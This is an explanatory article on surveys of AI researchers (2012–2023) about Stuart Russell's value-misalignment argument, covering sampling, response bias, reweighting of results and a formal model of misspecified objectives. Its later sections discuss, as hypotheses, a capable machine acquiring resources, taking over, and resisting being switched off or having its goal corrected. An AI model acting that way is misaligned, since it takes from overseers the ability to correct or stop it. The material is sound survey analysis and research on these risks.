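# Surveys of AI researchers on the value-misalignment argument, 2014–2022

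## Background: the book, the argument and the surveys

Value misalignment is a mismatch between the goal a machine pursues and what people value. Some computer scientists and philosophers argue that a mismatch too small to matter in a weak system could do great harm in a very capable one. Since 2012, a few teams have run surveys that bear on whether AI researchers at large share that worry. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, ran three of them with various partners, in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Respondents to each read a short argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and were asked whether it "points at an important problem". The results have been cited well beyond the field, and the AI Impacts page for the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) lists citations from *The New York Times*, *The Economist*, *Vox* and *Politico*.

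### The book and the argument

In July 2014 Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at the University of Oxford, published *Superintelligence*, a book about machines far more intelligent than people (Bostrom 2014). He took up an idea of the mathematician I. J. Good from 1965. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that beat people at all intellectual work could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". Bostrom thought progress was unlikely to pause at the human level. He argued that people would find a superintelligent machine very hard to control, and that it might take over the world in pursuit of whatever goal it had. He wanted people to examine the prospect seriously even if its probability was only moderately small, and he was astonished that the founders of AI had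 mostly given no thought to risk.

That complaint raises the question of what the founders' successors think. Readers without technical training have no good way to check claims about machines that nobody has built, so the obvious step is to ask the people who build the present ones. Bostrom's first chapter ends with a look at surveys of expert opinion. Public statements were a poor guide, since the people who speak up may not be typical. AI Impacts wrote in its *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) that it was hard to tell whether such people were a loud minority or part of a much larger group with the same view.

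Russell's argument came out of the debate that followed the book. On 14 November 2014 the website Edge.org, which publishes conversations among scientists and writers, posted a talk by the computer scientist and musician Jaron Lanier. In *The Myth Of AI*, Lanier (2014) argued that the algorithms were fine and that the harm came from the mythology around them, including the fear that machines would take over. John Brockman, who introduced the talk, named *Superintelligence* as one reason the subject was being discussed again, and he invited comments of up to 500 words. Eighteen people are listed as commenters. Four days after the talk, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, posted *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014), which argued that some of the commenters had fallen for common misunderstandings of the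 case for concern.

Russell, one of the eighteen, is a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, and wrote the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* with Peter Norvig. In his comment, he argued that the danger comes from a machine that is good at making decisions but pursues a goal its designers specified imperfectly. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, which Russell advised, summarised the comment on 8 December in *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk* (2014). According to that summary, he thought that the more substantial arguments of Bostrom, the researcher Steve Omohundro and others had gone largely unchallenged. FHI reprinted much of the comment on its news page and introduced it as a description of FHI's own position.

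For the first survey, Bostrom and his colleague Vincent Müller approached their last group of experts in May 2013, about eighteen months before Russell wrote. Respondents gave probabilities for how good or bad the long-run outcome would be, so their answers are not evidence for or against Russell's argument.

### The surveys

In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) explain that some people were worried about superintelligent machines while others treated the subject as science fiction. They wanted to know how expert opinion was distributed, and invited four quite different groups to take the survey. In the letter to the most-cited researchers, they said that the results would go into Bostrom's forthcoming book.

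The later surveys form a series, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), with nearly the same questions each time. Katja Grace and John Salvatier of AI Impacts ran the first with three researchers at FHI. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2018) is the team's main report. They invited everyone who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML, in 2015, rather than hand-picked groups. AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022 with authors from the same two conferences, and in 2023 with authors from six venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports on the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

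| Survey | Fieldwork | Run by | Invited | Answers (response rate) | Russell's argument included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller–Bostrom poll | November 2012 to May 2013 (invitations) | Müller and Bostrom, FHI | 549 people: participants in conferences on the philosophy of AI and on artificial general intelligence, members of the Greek AI association, and 100 highly cited AI authors | 170 (31%) | No |
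| 2016 ESPAI | 3 May to 28 June 2016 | AI Impacts with researchers at FHI | 1,634 authors from NIPS and ICML 2015 | 352 (21%) | Yes |
| 2022 ESPAI | 12 June to 3 August 2022 | AI Impacts | About 4,271 authors from NeurIPS and ICML 2021 | 738 (17%) | Yes |
| 2023 ESPAI | 5 to 24 October 2023 | AI Impacts with researchers at Bonn, Oxford and elsewhere | Over 20,000 authors from NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI and the journal JMLR | 2,778 (15%) | Yes |

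The totals in the table are larger than the number of people who judged Russell's argument. To keep the questionnaire short, the ESPAI teams gave each respondent a random selection of the questions. In 2022, for instance, 738 people took part, but only 263 answered the question on how much society should prioritise AI safety research.

In 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues also surveyed the same kind of conference authors. Their survey is missing from the table because they reworded many questions and changed the definition of the machine they asked about. AI Impacts regards much of the survey's data as not directly comparable.

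Müller and Bostrom name no funder in their acknowledgements. The 2016 team thanked FHI, the Future of Life Institute (a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies) and the Open Philanthropy Project, a large American grant-maker, for their support. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the research on the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The FTX Future Fund encouraged the 2022 survey, but the cryptocurrency exchange behind it went bankrupt before the expected money arrived.

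Most of these organisations either study the risks of advanced AI or fund others to do so. The 2016 team thanked Bostrom for inspiring their work and chose to test an argument that FHI had already presented as its own view. These connections are a reason to check the surveys' wording and sampling, though they don't invalidate the data. Outsiders can check both because the organisers published their questions and anonymised data.

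### High-level machine intelligence, in two versions

All four surveys concern high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI. Müller and Bostrom coined the term to avoid phrases such as "artificial general intelligence" and "singularity", which respondents might associate with a particular camp. They defined HLMI as a machine able to do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They later conceded that "most" was vague, since it could mean most existing professions or the professions in which most people work.

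Surveys from 2016 onward used a much more demanding definition, under which HLMI exists when unaided machines can "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were asked to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider whether such machines were feasible, regardless of whether anyone adopted them. AI Impacts changed the definition partly because it feared that people had taken the old one to mean a rather low level of performance.

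A system that did most jobs as well as an average worker, but cost more than the worker's wages and couldn't match a good surgeon, would count as HLMI under the 2012 definition but not under the 2016 one. Grace and colleagues point out that respondents should therefore expect the later kind of HLMI to arrive later, other things being equal. The change also affects the question about good and bad outcomes, because respondents in every survey were told to assume that HLMI will exist at some point, and those in 2012 and 2016 were given different definitions of it. The label for the worst of the five possible outcomes differed too. Müller and Bostrom glossed "extremely bad" as "existential catastrophe", while the ESPAI teams wrote "e.g. human extinction".

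### Reading survey figures

The response rate is the share of invited people who answer, so it depends slightly on who counts as invited. In the 2023 survey, 2,778 of more than 20,000 people answered, which is just under 14%. The published rate of 15% must therefore be based on a smaller total, perhaps one that excludes dead email addresses.

A low response rate makes participation bias possible, which arises when people who answer a survey hold different views from those who do not. Suppose a survey invites 100 researchers, 40 of them worried about AI and 60 not. If 20 of the worried researchers and 10 of the others reply, the response rate is 30%, and worried researchers make up two thirds of the replies but only two fifths of those invited. If 12 and 18 reply instead, the response rate is still 30%, but the replies match the invited group. The response rate alone therefore cannot show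 whether a survey is biased, and some independent information about the people who did not reply is also needed.

A framing effect is a change in people's answers when a question's wording changes but its substance doesn't. The standard example in these surveys concerns dates. Researchers can ask in which year the chance of HLMI will reach 50% (the fixed-probabilities framing) or what the chance of HLMI is by a given year (the fixed-years framing). Someone who answers "2050" to the first question should answer "50%" when the second names 2050. The ESPAI teams gave each version to a random half of their respondents, and the two halves' answers were inconsistent.

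The median and the mean are two kinds of average. Suppose five researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 54%. The median is the middle answer when the answers are put in order, here 5%. The mean is the sum divided by five, here 14%. If the last researcher's answer changes from 54% to 99%, the mean rises to 23% and the median remains 5%. A very worried minority can therefore raise the mean without changing the median.

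The numbers in the example are invented, but they have the same median (5%) and mean (14%) that AI Impacts found for a single question in 2022. Either figure is a fair summary as long as the writer says which it is. Comparisons between surveys can easily go wrong because Müller and Bostrom gave only means for their question about outcomes, while AI Impacts leads with medians. Also, each respondent's five probabilities had to add up to 100%, but the medians for the five outcomes in 2022 add up to only 60%.

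### Importance, correctness and catastrophe

A researcher can hold any one of three opinions without the other two: that Russell pointed at an important problem, that his argument is correct, or that advanced AI will end in catastrophe. An engineer who has seen a recommendation system fill people's screens with junk to get clicks may well consider badly specified goals a very important problem, but still doubt Russell's further claim that a sufficiently capable system will try to keep itself running and acquire resources. Another engineer may accept the whole argument and expect the field to solve the problem in time. Russell himself leaned that way. In the passage that FHI reprinted, he saw "cause for optimism", provided that researchers came to treat the problem as an intrinsic part of AI. Someone who finds the whole argument silly may still expect catastrophe, because people could use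 AI to engineer a virus.

The ESPAI questionnaires cover the first and last of these opinions. On importance, respondents chose one of five answers, from "not a real problem" to "among the most important problems in the field", and the results are percentages of people. On catastrophe, each respondent gave a probability. A median of 5% for an extremely bad outcome means that at least half of respondents put the chance at 5% or more and at least half put it at 5% or less, not that 5% of researchers expect such an outcome.

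For Russell's argument, the survey organisers asked about the importance of the problem, the value of working on it now, and its difficulty. They did not ask whether the argument was correct, although elsewhere in the same questionnaires they set out the argument for an intelligence explosion and asked how likely it was to be "broadly correct", with five bands of probability to choose from.

It is easy to confuse thinking Russell's problem important with accepting his argument, and the surveys' organisers have done so too. In its summary of the 2016 results, AI Impacts reported "broad support" among machine-learning researchers for the "premises and conclusions of AI safety arguments". It cited the findings that many respondents thought Russell's problem important and worth working on, that the median respondent saw some chance of an extremely bad outcome, and that nearly half wanted more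 safety research. Those findings may be enough to show support for some of the conclusions, but they are weak evidence of support for the premises, because a respondent could have given all of those answers while rejecting much of Russell's argument.

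## The Müller–Bostrom poll of 2012–2013

Müller and Bostrom reported in their abstract that experts saw a chance of "about one in three" that very capable machines would turn out bad or extremely bad for humanity. The exact figure was 31%. About two thirds of the answers came from people at conferences that Müller or Bostrom had organised or hosted. The most-cited researchers in the poll put the chance at 21%.

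### The four groups

In November 2012 Müller and Bostrom wrote to the 88 participants of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, which Müller had organised in Thessaloniki the year before, and 43 answered. Müller and Bostrom describe the participants as mostly theorists who did no technical work and often distrusted claims of easy progress.

The second group was 111 people who attended two linked conferences in Oxford in December 2012. One was about artificial general intelligence (AGI), the attempt to build a machine with general ability instead of programs for particular tasks, and the other was about the impacts and risks of such machines. The organisers announced the poll at the meeting and sent it out about ten days later, and 72 people answered. Most of this group did technical work, but on AGI, which only a small minority of AI researchers pursued at the time.

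In April 2013 the request went to the mailing list of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, which had about 250 members and admitted only published researchers. Twenty-six answered. For the last group, in May, Müller and Bostrom took a ranking of the most-cited AI authors from Microsoft's academic search engine, replaced those who had died to keep the list at 100, and searched the web for addresses. These researchers were senior and older than the average academic, and many were in the United States. Twenty-nine answered.

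The response rates were 49%, 65%, 10% and 29%, or 31% overall. Müller and Bostrom thought the rates differed partly because the conference-goers knew them and most of the others probably did not. Anyone who belonged to two groups received one questionnaire but was counted in both, so the 170 responses may come from slightly fewer than 170 people.

### The letter and the questions

The letter to the most-cited authors began by mentioning their prominence in the field, promised anonymity and said the form would take a few minutes. It also gave the full title of the book that would use the results, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*. Disclosing this was good practice, but researchers could guess the author's view from the word "Dangers", and those who found the subject silly had a reason to delete the email. Müller and Bostrom tried to prevent that by asking people to reply "even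 (or especially) if you think this exercise is futile or misguided". They sent two reminders, ten days apart.

The questionnaire fitted on one web page. It began with the definition of HLMI and then put four questions.

The first question was which research approaches might contribute most to HLMI, with 17 options to tick. Müller and Bostrom say its main purpose was to "prime" respondents to think about what building HLMI would involve before they named a date. They also checked whether people who favoured a particular approach gave unusual dates, and found no such pattern. Cognitive science came first, at 48%, and artificial neural networks fourth, at 40%. Whole brain emulation, copying a particular brain in software, got 46% from the AGI group and 0% from the most-cited authors.

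The list of fourteen routes to high-level machine intelligence may have primed respondents to give earlier dates, by making the technology seem closer, or later ones, by reminding them how much remained to be done. Every respondent saw the same list, so the data can't show whether it affected their estimates.

For the second question, respondents gave the years by which HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing, assuming science continued without major disruption. They could pick any year up to 5000, or tick "never". For the third, they assumed HLMI would exist at some point and gave the probability that, within two years and within 30 years of its arrival, there would be machine intelligence that "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions". Müller and Bostrom call this superintelligence when they report the answers, but the word wasn't in the question.

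The fourth question again assumed that HLMI would exist and asked how good or bad its long-run effect on humanity would be. Respondents divided 100% probability among five outcomes.

In 1972, the AI researcher Donald Michie had already polled 67 British and American computer scientists and asked some of them about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. According to Müller and Bostrom, about half of those who answered called the risk negligible, most of the rest called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming.

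### The answers by group

The dates and the chances of superintelligence in the table are medians. The outcome figures are means.

| | Most-cited authors (29) | Greek association (26) | Philosophy of AI (43) | AGI (72) | All (170) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI by | 2024 | 2020 | 2023 | 2022 | 2022 |
| 50% chance of HLMI by | 2050 | 2050 | 2048 | 2040 | 2040 |
| 90% chance of HLMI by | 2070 | 2093 | 2080 | 2065 | 2075 |
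| Superintelligence within 2 years of HLMI | 5% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 10% |
| Superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI | 50% | 55% | 60% | 90% | 75% |
| Extremely good | 20% | 31% | 17% | 28% | 24% |
| On balance good | 40% | 30% | 24% | 25% | 28% |
| More or less neutral | 19% | 20% | 23% | 12% | 17% |
| On balance bad | 13% | 13% | 17% | 12% | 13% |
| Extremely bad | 8% | 6% | 18% | 24% | 18% |

In three of the four groups, the median year for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2048 or 2050. The AGI group's median was 2040, and the group was so large that the combined median was also 2040. These medians exclude everyone who ticked "never". This hardly affects the 50% date, for which only seven people ticked it, but 28 people (16.5%) did so for the 90% date, and counting them would move that median later than 2075.

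Taken literally, many of the sceptical answers were inconsistent. Nearly 18% of respondents, about 30 people, ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim" in the first question. Anyone who meant that should also have ticked "never" for a 50% chance of HLMI, but only seven people did. The others may have ticked the first option as a general complaint about the field.

The computer scientist Toby Walsh thought the mix of respondents had made the dates too early. In *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), he pointed out that only 29 of the 170 were leading AI researchers by the poll's own ranking, while the largest group worked on general intelligence and might be expected to think it was near. He then asked the same date question, with the same definition of HLMI, of 200 authors from two AI conferences and 101 robotics experts. Their median dates for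 a 50% chance were 2061 and 2065. Readers of a news website who took the same survey gave a median of 2039, so on this question Müller and Bostrom's sample looked more like those readers than like Walsh's experts.

That comparison is a little unfair because Walsh compared the new figures with the combined median of 2040. Against the two technical groups' median of 2050, the gap for AI experts shrinks from 21 years to 11. Walsh's respondents had also just sorted 70 occupations by whether machines could take them over within two decades, whereas the earlier poll's respondents had started with a list of research methods. Still, Walsh had a much larger sample of mainstream researchers, and they gave later dates than any of the four groups in 2012–2013.

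Opinions on what would follow HLMI differed more. The median member of the AGI group put the probability of superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI at 90%, while the median most-cited author put it at 50%. Müller and Bostrom wrote in their abstract that experts expect the step to superintelligence in less than 30 years, but 50% is a weak expectation, and the most-cited authors are the group most readers would think of as experts.

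The AGI group was the most polarised about outcomes. Its members put 52% of their probability on extremely good or extremely bad outcomes, whereas the most-cited authors put 28% there and gave 40%, their largest share, to "on balance good". Respondents from the philosophy conference expected HLMI about as late as the technical groups did, yet gave an extremely bad outcome 18%, more than twice the most-cited authors' figure. Expecting HLMI early therefore cannot by itself explain the pessimism.

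### Reweighting the outcome figures

The published average gives every answer the same weight, so each group counts in proportion to the number of its members who replied. The two conference groups supplied 115 of the 170 answers, or 68%. Leaving them out and averaging the two technical groups by size gives, for an extremely bad outcome,

(26 × 6% + 29 × 8%) ÷ 55 ≈ 7%.

The same calculation for the conference groups is (43 × 18% + 72 × 24%) ÷ 115, or about 22%. Both technical groups gave 13% for "on balance bad", so their total for the two bad outcomes is 20%, or one in five, compared with the published 31%, or "about one in three".

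Weighting the groups equally, or in proportion to the number of people invited, would be less drastic than dropping two of them. Either method would remove the advantage that the AGI group got from its high response rate.

| Weighting | On balance bad | Extremely bad | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 13% | 18% | 31% |
| Four groups equally | 14% | 14% | 28% |
| By number invited | 13% | 12% | 25% |
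| Most-cited authors only | 13% | 8% | 21% |
| Two technical groups only | 13% | 7% | 20% |

(Averaging the groups' rounded figures by number of answers gives 17% for extremely bad, a point below the published 18%. Rounding or a few skipped answers could explain that.)

The figure for "on balance bad" hardly changes with the choice of whom to count as an expert. Almost all of the difference is in the figure for existential catastrophe, which changes by a factor of two and a half.

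One can defend the larger figure on the grounds that people who have spent years thinking about general intelligence may know something about it that a specialist in image recognition does not. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, the notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, similarly suggests that researchers close to the work may be optimistic about dates because they understand it better. But people also choose a field because they already think it matters, and most of those who go to a conference on the impacts and risks of AGI already believe that it will have them. If the aim is to learn what AI researchers at large think, the 55 technical answers are the relevant ones. That is a small sample, and 26 of the answers came from a national association in which nine in ten members did not reply.

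A mean of 7% is also compatible with very different distributions of opinion. The mean for the 29 most-cited authors would be about 7% if two were certain of catastrophe and 27 ruled it out, or if all 29 said 7%. Distinguishing such cases requires the raw data, which are online.

The "one in three" sentence has another weakness, which reweighting can't fix. The fourth question was about the long-run effect of HLMI, a machine roughly as good as a typical worker. Müller and Bostrom headed the results "The impact of superintelligence" and concluded that experts think superintelligence "quite possibly bad for humanity". Some respondents will have had superintelligence in mind, having just answered a question about it. Others may have been judging HLMI itself, and for them a bad outcome could have meant mass unemployment.

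### Refusals and the follow-up

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI who had been a keynote speaker at the Thessaloniki conference, refused to take part. "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire", he wrote to the organisers. He thought that any discussion of imminent superintelligence was misguided and that the questionnaire was a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom printed his reply with his permission and called it characteristic.

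Dreyfus was partly right. The questionnaire didn't presuppose that HLMI was imminent, since respondents could answer "never" or the year 5000. But the third and fourth questions required them to assume that HLMI would exist, with no option to reject the assumption. Someone who thought the idea confused could either make up numbers for a situation he considered impossible or decline to take part. If many such people declined, the answers overstate how soon researchers expect HLMI and probably also how much they worry about it.

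To check for response bias, Müller and Bostrom randomly selected 28 people who had not replied, 11 from the philosophy conference and 17 from the most-cited list, and "pressured" them by personal email. They left out the AGI group because it already seemed biased the other way, and the Greek association because they couldn't tell which of its members had answered. Three people replied, one from the conference and two from the most-cited list.

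The two late respondents from the most-cited group gave 2025, on average, as the year by which HLMI had a 50% chance of arriving, 25 years before their group's median. The late respondent from the philosophy conference gave dates later than that group's median but earlier than its mean. Müller and Bostrom concluded that these answers did not support the worry that non-respondents expected HLMI later, but added that the sample was too small for confidence.

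The caution is needed, and the check is even weaker than it looks. Twenty-five of the 28 still didn't respond when pressed, and they are the most likely to resemble Dreyfus. The comparison also covers only the date question. Müller and Bostrom published nothing on how the three who eventually responded rated the outcomes, so the check can't show whether non-respondents were less worried than respondents.

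### The poll in *Superintelligence*

Bostrom discussed the poll in about three pages of the book. He printed the dates for all four groups. For the other two questions, he gave the results for the most-cited authors alongside those for the combined sample, so readers could see that the two differed. He said the numbers should be taken with "some grains of salt" because the samples were small and might not represent experts in general.

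His discussion gives the outcomes only as a bar chart and doesn't include the "one in three" figure. According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, the bars show "renormalized" medians. These are the median answers for the five outcomes, scaled to add up to 100%. A few very worried respondents affect such a chart less than they affect the means in the paper.

Bostrom did not use the poll to support his own forecasts, because he disagreed with its results on all three subjects. He thought the medians put too little probability on late dates, and that a 10% chance of no HLMI by 2075, or even 2100, was too low. He also expected superintelligence to follow HLMI sooner than the respondents did, and thought the outcome was more likely to be extremely good or extremely bad. His view of the outcome was closest to the AGI group's. He drew only a "weak conclusion" from the poll and similar surveys: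 HLMI had a fair chance of arriving by mid-century, the possible outcomes included human extinction, and the topic was "worth a closer look".

Bostrom's claim that the dates agreed with other surveys is more doubtful. At a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College for the fiftieth anniversary of AI, the organisers asked when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Müller and Bostrom themselves report that 100 of the 123 voters chose "more than 50 years" or "never". That result hardly matches a median of 2040, although simulating every aspect of intelligence is a higher bar than performing most professions, and the audience included graduate students.

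Press coverage omitted some of Bostrom's caveats. A Bloomberg story in the NZ Herald introduced the combined figures as the "best predictions" of the AI research community. It included a warning that people are bad at predicting the future, but also said that the brightest minds in the field expected human intellectual supremacy to end by mid-century. It did not mention how many of the respondents had been at the Oxford conferences.

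### Etzioni's counter-poll

Oren Etzioni, the chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, suspected that mainstream researchers would answer differently. In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent a one-question survey on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, whom it elects for sustained contributions to the field. The survey quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and asked when "we" would achieve it. Eighty fellows replied, or 41%. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the results, here with the number of people each percentage stands for:

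| When will we achieve superintelligence? | Share | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni published the results that September in *MIT Technology Review*, under a headline saying that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. BioEdge's *What the experts think of malign superintelligence* reports that he added the last two rows together and described superintelligence as "beyond the foreseeable horizon" for 92% of the fellows. He also printed comments from some of the fellows, one of whom called Bostrom a "professional scare monger" and compared him to Donald Trump.

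Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine. Dafoe was a political scientist at Yale and a research associate of Bostrom's institute, FHI, which noted the affiliation when it announced the reply. Russell had been one of the 80 respondents and had chosen "more than 25 years".

Dafoe and Russell's main objection, in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, was that Etzioni had not asked anyone about a threat. They wrote that his headline depended on treating anything more than 25 years away as no danger, and that by the same reasoning one should ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. Bostrom had written in his book that his argument did not require a breakthrough to be close. Others who worried about AI had made the same point before Etzioni's poll. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence*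 (2014) predicted that HLMI would arrive later than AI scientists tended to expect, but argued that research should start early because it would take several decades.

This objection succeeds. The 20 fellows who answered "never" presumably saw no threat from superintelligence. The poll doesn't show whether the other 60 saw one, and Russell's own answer shows that a worried person could easily be among the 54.

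Dafoe and Russell also argued that the two polls agreed. The most-cited authors in the earlier poll gave 2050 as their median year for an even chance of HLMI, which was 34 years away in 2016, and put the chance of superintelligence within 30 years after that at no better than even. People with those views would naturally choose "more than 25 years". But the agreement is loose, because a quarter of the fellows said "never". Only 4% of Müller and Bostrom's respondents said the chance of HLMI would never reach 50%, and 16.5% said it would never reach 90%. This may be because superintelligence is harder to build than HLMI, or because the fellows were more sceptical. Walsh thought Etzioni's question was too ambiguous and its categories too coarse for much of a comparison.

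Dafoe and Russell also presented the numbers in a way that favoured their own side. They wrote that Bostrom had surveyed the 100 most-cited AI researchers, and that more than half of the respondents saw at least a 15% chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome. They didn't mention that there were only 29 respondents, so "more than half" could be as few as 15 people. The 15% also combines both bad categories, so the majority could include researchers who gave 15% to "on balance bad" and nothing to catastrophe, and few would describe them as believing in an existential risk. The finding does show that more than two or three of the 29 were concerned about some kind of bad outcome.

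Etzioni's fellows are a better sample of established researchers than the 29 most-cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's poll. There were more of them, they replied at a higher rate, and the AAAI had not elected them for an interest in general intelligence. According to Walsh, they included Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks. Etzioni could have tested the claim in his headline by asking them Müller and Bostrom's fourth question.

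In a response dated 2 November 2016, which the magazine printed below the reply, Etzioni apologised for quoting the comparison with Trump. He agreed with Dafoe and Russell that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work and that scientists should assess claims about risk with data, and said his article had supplied such data. He did not address the objection that his survey contained no question about risk.

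## How the questionnaire stated Russell's argument

Two months after Etzioni's poll, the first ESPAI team gave researchers an argument for concern and asked them three questions about it. The text was an excerpt of about 170 words from Russell's comment on Edge.org, less than a third of the full comment. AI Impacts reused the same excerpt and questions in 2022.

### The argument in the excerpt

Russell began by saying that he was worried about machines that make good decisions, not about "spooky emergent consciousness." A machine doesn't need feelings to make good decisions, just as a chess program doesn't need them to win. He called a decision good if it had high expected utility. A utility function scores each possible outcome, and the expected utility of an action is the average score of its possible outcomes, weighted by likelihood.

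Russell then pointed to two problems. The utility function may not match human values, which are "very difficult to pin down". And any sufficiently capable system will try to stay in existence and acquire physical and computing resources, as means to complete its task rather than for their own sake.

The last step is a mathematical claim about a machine whose objective depends on only some of the variables it controls. Russell wrote that the machine will "often" set the other variables to extreme values, and that if people care about one of them, the result may be "highly undesirable". He compared this to the story of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then could not eat.

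The Midas problem requires only a mismatch in values. Even a machine with no tendency to protect itself can ruin something its designers forgot to mention. Self-protection matters afterward, because without it people could switch the machine off and correct its goal. The excerpt leaves readers to make that connection. Grace and colleagues used the argument again in their 2023 survey, and their report introduced it with only the Midas line, without mentioning survival or resources. Some respondents may well have read the argument the same way.

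### What the survey team left out

Russell's full comment opens with the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction one day after Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine". Russell said that this proved nothing about AI, but he thought a convincing argument for "a more-than-infinitesimal possibility" was enough to justify concern. Respondents saw none of this, so they did not know how little he thought he had to show.

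The team used an ellipsis to mark one cut, a clause in which Russell assumed that a human designer specifies the utility function. Many machine-learning systems learn their objectives from data, so a respondent who saw the clause might have objected that the argument did not apply to such systems.

The excerpt also stops just before Russell's statement that a highly capable decision maker "can have an irreversible impact on humanity". Without that sentence, the worst result in the text is a "highly undesirable" solution, which could describe a minor problem. In its introduction, the team wrote only that highly advanced AI "might pose a risk". A respondent could therefore agree with the whole text without believing in a catastrophe.

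Russell later wrote that, for practical reasons, researchers would have to solve the problem "even for relatively unintelligent AI systems". The team left this out and added "[with highly advanced AI]" to the first sentence of the excerpt. The addition fairly describes what he was discussing, but together the two changes make the problem look more distant than he thought it was. Respondents then had to say how valuable it was to work on the problem "today".

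Grace and colleagues said in their 2018 paper that the survey had used an excerpt of Russell's comment, and they linked to the full version. The questionnaires show no such link.

### Output and clean air

Suppose a machine that runs a factory has ten units of effort to divide between output and clean air. Its objective depends only on output, so n is 2 and k is 1. People need both, and the result's value to them is output multiplied by clean air.

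| Output (scored) | Clean air (not scored) | Machine's score | Value to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| 8 | 2 | 8 | 16 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The machine's score rises with every row, so it puts all ten units into output. It would do so even if the tenth unit added almost nothing to output, because clean air adds nothing to its score. People do best with five units in output and five in clean air. If the factory starts with two in output and eight in clean air, a weak optimiser that reaches only the second row benefits them, while a strong one that reaches the last row leaves them with nothing. This is why Russell emphasises the quality of decisions.

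The harm depends on what people value. If they cared only about the sum of output and clean air, every row would be worth ten to them and the extreme would do them no harm.

The extreme result also depends on output and clean air competing for the same resources. If the air filter has its own power supply and the ten units can go only into output, the machine puts all ten there but gains nothing by changing the filter, so the air stays as it was. Or if workers fall ill and production stops whenever clean air drops below three units, the machine will keep clean air at three and put seven into output. People would still prefer five and five, but neither has gone to zero. Because of cases like these, Russell could say only that the extreme result occurs "often".

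### A formal version and its conditions

Economists know this problem well in its human form, in which a principal, such as an employer, delegates work to an agent whose incentives cover only part of what the principal wants. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) describes misaligned AI in the same terms.

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out when such an arrangement must end badly. They wrote the paper at the Berkeley research centre that Russell founded. In their model, people want more of each of L attributes of the world. The machine's objective rises with only J of them, where J is smaller than L. All the attributes draw on limited resources, so beyond some point more of one means less of another.

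Their first theorem states the last step of Russell's argument without the word "often". If the machine settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its objective ends at its lowest possible value. If a missing attribute were still above its minimum, the machine could improve its score by lowering that attribute slightly and using the freed resources to raise one that is in the objective, so it would not yet have settled.

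Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that such a state need not be bad, as the case where people care only about the sum also shows. Their second theorem gives two conditions under which the machine will eventually push human utility below a given level, however low. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either physically impossible or worse than that level. Second, at least one missing attribute must be able to fall far enough.

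The model's example is a website that ranks posts. Its designers score ad revenue and the quality of engagement but leave out the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The value to people is the sum of all four attributes, whose squares can add up to at most 100. The highest possible total is 20, with each attribute at 5. A machine that maximises only the two scored attributes raises each to about 7.1 and leaves the others at zero, for a total of about 14. That is a loss of about 30%, which is bad for a website but far from catastrophic. The theorem gives unlimited losses only where an unscored attribute can keep falling.

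Designers can also avoid the result by making the machine leave the missing attributes as they are, though Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell admit that this is hard when nobody can list them. Another way is to revise the objective at regular intervals, which works in their model if the machine wastes no resources, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and does not stop them from changing its goal. A machine that protected itself and its goal, as Russell expected, would fail to meet the last condition.

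### Objections and replies

Lanier objected in the original Edge talk that good decisions were not the source of the danger. He imagined cheap assassination drones made on 3D printers. The drones would kill people whether teenagers, terrorists or an AI system sent them, so he argued that society should deal with the drones and stop worrying about the algorithm. Others worry more about who owns the technology. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, one respondent thought the most pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways".

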